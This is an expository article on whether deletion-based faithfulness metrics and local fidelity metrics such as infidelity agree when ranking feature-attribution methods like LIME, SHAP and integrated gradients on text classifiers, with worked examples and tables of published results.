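# Do faithfulness and local fidelity metrics agree when ranking feature-attribution methods for text classifiers?

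## Text classifiers, feature attributions and what it means to rank them

A text classifier is a model that sorts text into classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which have too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why a particular review was classified as positive. Feature-attribution methods partly explain a prediction by giving each word a number for its part in it. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often produce different numbers for the same text, so researchers have devised metrics to judge which method describes the classifier best. Faithfulness metrics measure how the output changes when the words an attribution ranks highest are deleted, or when only those words are kept. Local fidelity metrics measure how accurately the attribution predicts the change in output when the text changes.

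Faithfulness and local fidelity metrics only partly agree when ranking feature-attribution methods. They agree fairly well on clear failures, such as random numbers in place of an attribution, but much less on the order of the methods that work. The main reason is that they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a list of word scores has no fixed meaning. The list can be read as a prediction of how the output will change, as an order of importance, or just as a way of picking out a handful of words, and it can be right on one reading but wrong on another.

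### The model score and the attribution

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the example sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Suppose a classifier gives the class "positive" a probability of 0.96 for this sentence. The model score, s, is the probability or the logit (the network's raw output before it becomes a probability) of the class that the classifier predicted for the original text, so here s is 0.96. That class stays fixed when the text changes. If deleting "amazingly well" makes the classifier switch to "negative", s is still the score for "positive", now below 0.5.

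The choice between probability and logit can change which deletion appears to do more damage. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, which is the logit scale when there are two classes. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is larger in probability, at 0.1, but smaller in log-odds, at 0.4.

An attribution is a vector φ with one number for each word. For the cop story it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

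| A | cop | story | that | understands | the | medium | amazingly | well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A positive number means the word pushed the classifier towards "positive", and a negative number means it pushed the other way. These nine numbers add up to 0.46, the difference between 0.96 and the 0.50 that this imaginary classifier gives to an empty text. Some methods guarantee that the numbers add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

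The units are often tokens, the pieces into which a model's software splits the text, and a token can be smaller than a word. In an example from *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021), the software splits "deftly" into "def" and "tly", and each piece gets its own attribution score.

### Short sentences and long reviews

Two collections of film reviews appear often in this research. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from reviews, while IMDb consists of whole reviews from the film website. Zafar and colleagues count 9,613 texts in SST-2, averaging 19 words with a standard deviation of 9, and 50,000 in IMDb, averaging 227 words with a standard deviation of 168. Chan and colleagues train on 6,920 SST-2 sentences and test on 1,821, and they split IMDb in half. Many of the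 classifiers in these experiments are built on BERT, a 2018 language model, or its close relatives. These classifiers label roughly nine in ten reviews correctly.

The difference in length will matter a good deal. A sentence of 19 words has about 524,000 possible versions with some words missing, so a researcher can run the classifier on all of them. A review of 227 words has more than 10^68, so any metric or method that relies on altered texts can use only a tiny sample. Deleting the top-ranked tenth of the words removes two words from the sentence and 23 from the review. Long reviews are also repetitive. When a reviewer praises a film six times, removing one piece of praise may hardly change s, even though the classifier used it. Zafar and colleagues cap the input at 512 tokens, so their models don't process the end of the longest reviews.

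### The methods in the ranking

Three of the usual methods need access to the network's internals. The *gradient* method, also known as saliency, measures how fast s changes when the input changes very slightly. Each word enters the network as an embedding, which is a vector, so the gradient has many entries per word. The user has to reduce them to a single number by taking their mean or their L2 norm. The L2 norm is never negative, so attributions computed with it cannot mark a word as evidence against the class.

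*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual text, then multiplies the average by the change from baseline to text. The results for all the entries add up to s for the text minus s for the baseline. Zafar and colleagues' baseline is a text made up only of the model's token for unknown words. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the method by a conservation rule: the total stays the same at every layer, and the share that reaches each word is its attribution.

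The other three methods only need to run the classifier on altered texts. *Occlusion*, which Chan and colleagues call word omission, removes one word at a time and records the drop in s. *LIME* makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the classifier near one text, and its coefficients are the attribution. LIME therefore minimises the kind of error that a local fidelity score measures, which gives it an advantage in rankings based on such a score.

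*SHAP* is based on Shapley values from game theory. If the review's words are added to an empty text one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the average change in s when that word is added, taken over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey note that exact computation is generally out of reach beyond about 20 words, so the common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to altered texts. KernelSHAP is therefore closely related to LIME but uses different weights.

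### From scores to rankings

To rank these methods, a researcher chooses a classifier and a set of test texts, computes an attribution for every text with every method, and uses the metric to assign each attribution a number. A method's score is the average of its numbers over the texts, and the methods are ranked by score. Some methods are slow, so the set of texts may be small. Zafar and colleagues, for example, draw 1,000 texts at random from each test set. Many studies also include random attributions as a baseline that every real method should beat.

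Two rankings of the same n methods are usually compared by a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (exact reverse). Spearman's version takes the difference d between a method's two ranks and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's version looks at pairs of methods. With C the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders,

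τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Here is an invented case with four methods and a random floor.

| | Rank under metric A | Rank under metric B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| LIME | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Random numbers | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. Of the ten pairs, the four that involve the random numbers keep their order and the other six reverse, so τ = −0.2. The metrics rank the real methods in exactly opposite orders, so both correlations are −1 without the random row. Including that row makes the metrics look largely unrelated instead. Agreement on an obviously bad method can hide much disagreement about the others, so a reported correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which methods it covers.

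Metrics don't always agree even on which methods fail. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) used tabular spam data to test a metric that perturbs the top-ranked features. When the perturbation was one kind of random noise, the metric ranked random attribution scores above a version of integrated gradients.

Reversals as sharp as the invented one do occur, at least on single texts. Chan and colleagues compared four methods on the cop story under two faithfulness scores. Sufficiency keeps only the top words and measures how far s falls. The flip score is the fraction of words that must be deleted, highest-ranked first, before the predicted class changes. Sufficiency ranked occlusion first, followed by integrated gradients, the gradient method and LIME. The flip score ranked LIME first and occlusion last, with the other two still second and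 third. The rank correlations are ρ = −0.8 and τ = −0.67, even though both scores belong to the family that deletes or keeps words. One sentence is little evidence about averages over a whole data set, but this example shows that faithfulness scores can disagree with each other as well as with local fidelity.

The smallest disagreement between two metrics is a rank reversal, in which they put the same two attributions in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if at least one reversal exists for some model score and some text. They prove this for every pair of three metrics: sufficiency (which keeps the top words), comprehensiveness (which removes them) and infidelity (a local fidelity score). Because one reversal is enough for the proof, the result doesn't show how often reversals occur on real reviews.

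### Two kinds of disagreement

Disagreement among metrics differs from disagreement among methods, which researchers described first. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. On a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, LIME's word rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.273 with those from the other five methods, and KernelSHAP's had an average of 0.113. In a second study, 14 participants said they met such conflicts in their daily work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflicts, and another 36% described no way to resolve them.

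Two methods can disagree and both be correct if they compare the input with different baselines. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline where both are 0, integrated gradients splits the credit evenly. With a baseline where the first is already 1, it gives all the credit to the second.

When feature-attribution methods differ, metrics are supposed to show which one to use. If every metric ranked the same method first, one could use that method and the differences would not matter much. Barr and colleagues tested whether the metrics agree by ranking many sets of explanations under each metric and correlating the rankings. They found little consensus. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read document pages, several faithfulness scores correlated strongly with one another, but infidelity correlated with none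 of them.

### Faithful to the model, or plausible to people

These metrics don't measure whether an attribution looks sensible to a reader. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats making sense to the user and accurately reflecting the model as separate criteria for an explanation. If a classifier has learned from its training data to associate the word "cop" with good reviews, a faithful attribution gives "cop" a high score, which most people will find silly. They will prefer an attribution that highlights "amazingly well", even though it hides the flaw. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) similarly notes that users may not prefer faithful explanations of weak models.

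People easily confuse plausibility with faithfulness. When participants in the second study by Krishna and colleagues explained why they trusted one attribution over another, about a third of their reasons were that it matched their intuition better. Some benchmarks also include passages that human annotators marked as the evidence for a label. An attribution's overlap with those passages measures plausibility, and it bears on faithfulness only if the classifier uses the same evidence as the annotators.

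### The same names for different things

Terms in this literature are used inconsistently, partly for historical reasons. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the formulas and found the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) reports that "fidelity" first meant how accurately a surrogate reproduces the decisions of the model it imitates. Many attribution methods have no surrogate, and "faithfulness" was introduced as a related idea that could cover them, mostly by deleting important words, but later authors used both words for both ideas.

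"Infidelity" is the most confusing term. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) use it for a prediction error, the squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. Zafar and colleagues use it for the percentage of tokens that one has to drop before the predicted class flips. Lower is better in both, so a reader can't tell from a table of results which one is meant. Conversely, *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) uses "faithfulness" for a kind of fidelity, the share of altered inputs on which a surrogate gives nearly the same output as the model. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), "fidelity" means whether the features that an explanation marks as important truly are, which one can check directly where a ground truth exists.

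It is safer to identify these metrics by what they compute. A deletion score measures the change in s when the top-ranked words are removed or when only those words are kept. Local fidelity compares the outputs an explanation predicts for altered texts with the classifier's actual outputs. Explanation error is the distance between an attribution and a reference treated as correct.

| Name in the source | Source | What it computes | Kind of metric |
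|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Yeh and colleagues | Squared gap between predicted and actual change in output | Local fidelity |
| Infidelity | Zafar and colleagues | Percentage of tokens dropped before the class flips | Deletion score |
| Fidelity | Mollas and colleagues, on the early usage | Accuracy of a surrogate against the model's decisions | Surrogate accuracy, the forerunner of local fidelity |
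| Fidelity | *Fairness via Explanation Quality* | Match between top-ranked features and the truly important ones | Explanation error, where a ground truth exists |
| Faithfulness | Chan and colleagues | Change in output after removing or keeping top words | Deletion score |
| Faithfulness | *Is Ignorance Bliss?* | Share of altered inputs where surrogate and model nearly agree | Local fidelity |

"Completeness" also has more than one meaning. Sarpong and Commey use it for the property that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, but Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use it as a synonym for faithfulness.

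## Faithfulness scores that delete or keep words

Deletion scores are based on the expectation that if a classifier relied on the words an attribution ranks highest, s will fall a lot when those words are removed and hardly at all when only those words remain. Researchers have to decide how many words to remove, what to put in the gaps, and whether to record the size of the fall or only a change of class. These choices can change the same attribution's score considerably.

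### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC and the flip score

Take a text x of N words and sort the words by attribution, highest first. At k words, the two basic scores are

Comp(k) = s(x) − s(x without its top k words)

Suff(k) = s(x) − s(the top k words alone).

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident given only the kept words than given the whole text. No single k is obviously right, so researchers tend to average over several. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average over 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

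AOPC extends the average to every step of the removal:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [s(x) − s(x without its top k words)], with k running from 1 to N.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compute both basic scores this way. For comprehensiveness, they remove words from the top of the ranking. For sufficiency, they start from the bottom, so the top-ranked words go last. Conventions differ, with some authors stopping after a fixed number L of words. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give a version that divides by L + 1 instead of L.

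The decision-flip score ignores the size of the fall and looks only at the predicted class:

Flip = k*/N, where k* is the smallest number of top-ranked words whose removal changes the class.

Zafar and colleagues found large differences between methods in the share of tokens that had to be removed before the predicted class flipped, where a lower share is better. For their BERT classifier on IMDb, the average was 10% when tokens were removed in KernelSHAP's order and 58% when they were removed in random order.

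They also tested classifiers whose final layers had random weights. Every method still beat random order, and on SST-2 with BERT, KernelSHAP's order needed only about half as many removals as random order. Some words still affect an untrained classifier's output more than others, and an attribution can describe that correctly. Beating random order is therefore weak evidence that an attribution reflects anything the classifier learned from reviews.

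### One review scored by hand

Crothers and colleagues report a classifier's probabilities for an excerpt from a positive SST-2 review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful" first, then "images", "solemn", "The" and "and". They removed the words in this order twice, once by replacing each word with the model's unknown-word token and once by deleting it.

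| Removed so far | s with unknown token | Fall | s with deletion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.991 | | 0.991 | |
| beautiful | 0.976 | 0.015 | 0.986 | 0.005 |
| + images | 0.964 | 0.027 | 0.964 | 0.027 |
| + solemn | 0.717 | 0.274 | 0.880 | 0.111 |
| + The | 0.860 | 0.131 | 0.942 | 0.049 |
| + and | 0.948 | 0.043 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

Comprehensiveness at three words, half the text, is 0.274 when the unknown token replaces them and 0.111 when they are deleted. The average fall over the five steps (AOPC with L = 5) is 0.098 with the unknown token and 0.047 with deletion. The classifier, the text and the attribution are the same, so the factor of two comes entirely from how the words are removed.

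The class never flips. Crothers and colleagues give such a text the worst possible flip score, as if flipping the class had required removing all its words, even though s fell to 0.717 as words were removed.

The deletion column also gives the sufficiency of an absurd attribution that ranks the six words in exactly the opposite order. The classifier gives its top word, "words", a probability of 0.946 on its own, so Suff(1) is only 0.045. Sufficiency is 0.049 for "and words" and 0.111 for "The and words". This attribution scores very well despite ranking "beautiful" last because the classifier labels almost any fragment of this review positive, which makes nearly any choice of words look sufficient.

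Many texts never flip. With integrated gradients, 35% of the SST-2 texts that Crothers and colleagues tested on BERT kept their class at every step. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and its relative RoBERTa were about equally accurate, but 9% of the texts never flipped for BERT, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. About 91% of those comments are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment will rarely make it toxic, however good the ranking.

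### Only the order of the words counts

The invented attribution for the cop story gave "amazingly" 0.20 and "well" 0.15. Multiplying all nine numbers by ten turns these into 2.0 and 1.5, which can't be right as claims about the classifier, since removing a word can't lower a probability by 2. But the words stay in the same order, so the researcher removes the same words at each step and runs the classifier on the same altered texts. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC and the flip score therefore stay the same. They also stay the same if the numbers are cubed, or changed in any other way that keeps their order.

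When a score uses a single k, even the order of the words within the top k does not affect it. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, illustrate this with two toy attributions that share the top words "like" and "movie" but rank and weight them differently. Both get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The sizes of the attributions within the top k never matter, though their signs can in some implementations. Hase and colleagues, for example, keep fewer than k words when some of the top k have negative scores.

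A method can therefore do well on these scores without estimating each word's contribution. Hase and colleagues tested a random search, which draws many random sets of words, runs the classifier on each, and returns the set with the best score, but doesn't estimate how much each word contributed. They limited each method to a fixed number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation. On five datasets, with two ways of training the classifier, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

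### What to put in the gap

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a word:

- deleting it and closing the gap
- replacing it with the model's mask token, which BERT-style models see in their initial training
- replacing its embedding with a vector of zeros
- leaving the text alone but switching off the model's attention to that word
- letting a language model such as BERT propose words for the gaps, and averaging the classifier's output over the proposals, weighted by how likely each one is.

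They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens each time, so they took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more like the text the classifier was trained on.

The mask token and the attention switch did best. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention switch. Refilling with a language model did worst, regularly scoring more than 10 points below the best method.

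That last result is surprising, because refilling is the only one of the five that produces ordinary sentences. But accuracy may be an unfair test of refilling. When 80% of a positive review is missing, a language model may well fill the gaps with complaints, and a classifier that then predicts "negative" is correct for the refilled text.

Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar text is a problem because training data do not settle what a classifier does with inputs unlike any it was trained on. Suppose BERT is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and its outputs are then explained by masking. Every explanation compares the output for a word with the output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training. The output for the mask token depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings, so the explanation does too, whereas most people expect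 an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. The more usual worry is that nobody can tell whether s fell because information was removed or because the text became strange. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained model, since replacing the words is clearly what changed the output.

### Natural edits, or a classifier that is used to gaps

One remedy is to rewrite the words instead of removing them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) fine-tuned three language models as editors. They trained each editor to restore the original from a text with 5 to 50% of its tokens masked, followed by the correct label. In the test, they masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and gave the editor the classifier's second most likely label instead. If the new text didn't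 flip the classifier's prediction, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The score is the average share of tokens masked, which makes it a flip score with fluent replacements.

They ran it on SST-2, IMDb and AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. The classifier was Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, either fine-tuned for the task or used off the shelf in its instruction-following version. To check whether the altered texts were natural, they measured each one's probability under the model and counted it as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original texts. For the off-the-shelf model on SST-2, the results across three attribution methods were as follows.

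| Way of removing words | Out-of-distribution texts |
|---|---|
| Unknown token | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 93–99% |
| Attention switched off | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Rewriting by an editor | 1–11% |

For the fine-tuned classifier, the figure was at most 2.3% for every kind of removal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh infer that fine-tuned models are robust to damaged text. But they cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unusual style, so the check may have stopped working. The accuracy losses that Hase and colleagues measured were in fine-tuned classifiers.

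Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods under all seven kinds of replacement (three editors and four kinds of removal). For the fine-tuned classifier, the seven rankings correlated well with one another. For the off-the-shelf model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed, so the order of the methods depended on how the researchers removed the words.

Rewriting words doesn't directly measure how much they mattered to the original prediction. The editor is meant to produce text that fits the other class, and it may do so by changing a word that hardly affected the original prediction, for example by turning "a" into "no". It may also exploit shortcuts in the classifier, according to the paper. The range of results is also narrow. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned classifier, the best attribution needed about 32% masking and random scores needed about 45%.

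The other remedy is to change the classifier. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the kinds of removal almost disappeared.

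It also changed the scores. The table shows results for three methods on SNLI, in percentage points. Anchors searches for a small set of words that nearly always determines the prediction.

| Method | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, trained on gaps | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
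| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |

LIME and Anchors swap places on sufficiency, and integrated gradients goes from far behind to close behind. The order on comprehensiveness stays the same. The swap suggests that some of Anchors' lead came from the way a standard classifier behaves on fragments. Hase and colleagues say it is easier to find sets of words that push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 when the altered texts are unlike its training texts. The swap doesn't show that the first order was wrong, because these are different classifiers with freshly computed attributions.

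*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from fine-tuning to pretraining. It describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring masked text. Training hides each token with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, so the model is trained on texts with every amount of masking and learns to treat a mask as roughly "no information here". For input attribution, the paper uses occlusion, replacing a token with a mask and measuring the change in the logit.

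They require a faithful attribution to meet two conditions, validity and agreement. Validity means that the model's training covered the altered inputs used to test the attribution, and agreement means that the attribution predicts the effects of the alterations. Training with masked inputs ensures validity, but it can't ensure agreement when several words are removed. For example, if a review repeats its praise, masking the words of praise one at a time doesn't show the effect of masking them together, however much masked text the model was trained on.

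### Why AOPC misleads across models

Researchers also use AOPC to compare classifiers, assuming that a model with a higher value is easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that make such comparisons, and they use small examples to show why the comparisons are flawed.

Two linear models take four features, all equal to 1, and both output 1.0. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each model's weights are its correct attribution. Removing the first model's features one at a time, from the largest weight down, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the second model, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The second attribution scores higher, even though both are correct, because its model relies mostly on one feature.

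Interactions between features also affect the highest AOPC that a removal order can reach. Consider a model that outputs 0.7 if either of the first two features is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. Removing one member of a pair doesn't change the output while the other remains, so the best order reaches an AOPC of 0.60. If both members of a pair have to be present, removing one eliminates the pair's entire contribution, and the best order reaches 0.925.

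| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread over four features | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear, mostly one feature | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either of each pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both of each pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The highest attainable AOPC varies as much between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

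Normalized AOPC places each value between the two bounds for that model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Both linear models now score 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, as they should. Finding the bounds exactly is hard because the search has to try every order, and a 12-word text has 479 million of them. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each step. It takes about B × N² runs of the classifier. A beam of 5 was enough on four datasets, but AG News required 1,000. With a beam of 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a data-centre GPU, and one of 512 tokens took about ten.

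They then compared the rankings before and after normalization, using Kendall's τ.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
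| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A τ of 0.43 means more than a quarter of the pairs changed order, so published comparisons between models may well be wrong. The rankings of attribution methods barely changed on the three review datasets and changed somewhat more on the other two.

Normalization can't change the order of methods on a single text and model, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another. It can change the order of their averages over texts, because texts with a narrow range between the bounds gain weight. Suppose AOPC can run from 0 to 0.1 on one text and from 0 to 0.8 on another. Method A scores 0.09 and 0.40, and method B scores 0.02 and 0.50. B has the higher raw average, 0.26 against 0.245, but A has the higher average after normalization, 0.70 against 0.41. The figures for reviews suggest that such reversals are rare on those texts.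 Someone who only wants to rank methods on one classifier can usually skip the extra computation.

### Hiding words in proportion to their attribution

All the scores so far treat a word as wholly present or wholly absent. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use the attributions' values, which must lie between 0 and 1, as well as their order. Soft sufficiency keeps each entry of a word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's attribution and otherwise sets it to zero, so a word with an attribution of 0.9 keeps about nine tenths of its entries. Soft comprehensiveness removes each entry with that probability, so the same word loses about nine tenths.

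Let D₀ be the fall in s when every embedding is zero, D_keep the fall when words survive in proportion to their attribution, and D_remove the fall when they vanish in that proportion. Negative falls count as zero. The formulas then reduce to

Soft-NS = 1 − D_keep/D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove/D₀.

The N stands for "normalized", which here means divided by D₀, the effect of an empty input. Normalized AOPC uses bounds instead. Higher is better for both normalized scores, whereas lower is better for plain sufficiency. Dividing by D₀ accounts for classifiers like the one above that label nearly any fragment positive, but the result becomes unstable when D₀ is close to zero.

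Zhao and Aletras report that the soft scores separate real attributions from random ones more often than the hard versions do. The soft scores don't fully solve the problem of 10φ, however. An attribution of 2.0 is not a probability, so one has to rescale it, and dividing by the range of the attributions would cancel the factor of ten again. Unlike the hard versions, the soft scores do depend on the relative spacing of the attributions, so three words at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a different result from three words at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

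### Correcting for how much text remains

The soft scores introduced a new bias. When a method gives high numbers to many words, Soft-NS hides less of the text, so s falls less whether or not the method chose the right words. Huang and Chan (2026) measured this bias in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* by prompting Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B to label IMDb reviews. Their variant of the scores hides whole tokens and measures the change in the model's full next-word distribution instead of the fall in s.

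On Soft-NS, random scores kept an average of 80 words per review and ranked second of eight methods. Integrated gradients kept 18 and ranked third. Value Zeroing, which measures how much the model's internal representations change when one token's contribution is set to zero, kept 8 and ranked last.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the new scores average π. For example, three words with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an expected share of 50%. With α = 2, the scores become 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the share to 36% without changing how the words rank. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

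The correction greatly changes the order of the methods. On IMDb, random scores came last on corrected Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. Value Zeroing and raw attention weights took the top two places, after ranking in the bottom two for Llama before the correction. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between Llama's old and new orders is negative. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, lost the first place it had held before the correction, when it kept 62 words.

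One argument against equalizing the share of words is that the corrected score then can't test whether an attribution is right about how much of the text the classifier used. An attribution that gives three words a high score and all others almost nothing implies that the classifier used very little of the text, but the correction adjusts every attribution to the same average. The curve over π recovers some of this information, since an attribution concentrated on a few words should do well when π is small. In practice, though, most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained.

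The correction also works less well elsewhere. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, random scores ranked fifth of eight methods on corrected Soft-NS for IMDb. Corrected Soft-NC did worse on SST-2, where Huang and Chan tested nine methods and random scores ranked first for one of the two smaller models and second for the other.

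## Local fidelity scores that predict changes in the model's output

Deletion scores use an attribution to decide which words to remove, while local fidelity scores treat its values as predictions. A researcher samples versions of the text with words missing, without consulting the attribution, and adds up the missing words' attributions to predict how far s will fall in each version. Running the classifier on those versions gives the actual falls, which the researcher compares with the predicted ones. Shanklin and colleagues call this a test of correspondence, because the attribution's values should predict or at least track the changes in s.

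### Infidelity

The best-known score of this kind is infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues define as

INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

For text, I has a 1 for each removed word and a 0 for each word that remains. The product φ·I is the sum of the removed words' attributions, and x − I is the text without those words. E is the average over removals drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses, and a lower score is better.

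In an example with invented probabilities, a classifier gives the review "Warm, funny, overlong" a 0.90 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, scores the three words 0.10, 0.20 and −0.05. Their Shapley values, rounded to one decimal, are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. There are seven ways to remove at least one word, and all count equally here.

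| Removed | s | Actual fall | Occlusion predicts | Squared gap | Shapley values predict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| funny | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.0100 |
| overlong | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.0025 |
| warm, funny | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| warm, overlong | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
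| funny, overlong | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| all three | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.40 | 0 |

The squared gaps average 0.0168 for occlusion and 0.0075 for the Shapley values. Occlusion's average is higher mainly because "warm" and "funny" can stand in for each other. Removing either word lowers the model's output only a little, but removing both lowers it by 0.60, twice what occlusion predicts. If the researcher removed only single words, occlusion would have an infidelity of exactly zero and would rank above the Shapley values, so the ranking depends heavily on which removals the researcher tests.

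Longer texts require sampling, and the size of the sample affects the result. Yeh and colleagues drew 1,000 altered versions of each input. In Captum, an open-source library of attribution tools, the infidelity function in *Metrics* draws ten by default. With so few, two methods with similar scores can easily swap ranks by chance.

### What an order of words leaves out

Both attributions rank "funny" first, "warm" second and "overlong" last. Deletion scores that use only the order are therefore the same for both, although one has less than half the infidelity of the other.

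Infidelity also rises when a low-ranked word has the wrong sign. If the Shapley value of "overlong" changes from −0.1 to 0.1, the ranking and the deletion scores stay the same. Infidelity rises from 0.0075 to 0.0389, because "overlong" is missing from four of the seven altered versions and the change predicted from the attributions is now less accurate in most of them. On a real review, comprehensiveness at 10% removes only the top-ranked tenth of the words, while random removals also test the rest.

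A disadvantage of infidelity is that small errors can add up on long texts. If an attribution scores each of 200 unimportant words 0.005 too high, removing half of them makes the predicted fall in the model's output too large by 0.5. The attribution would get a bad infidelity score, even though a reader wouldn't notice such small errors and the top ten words could still be the right ones.

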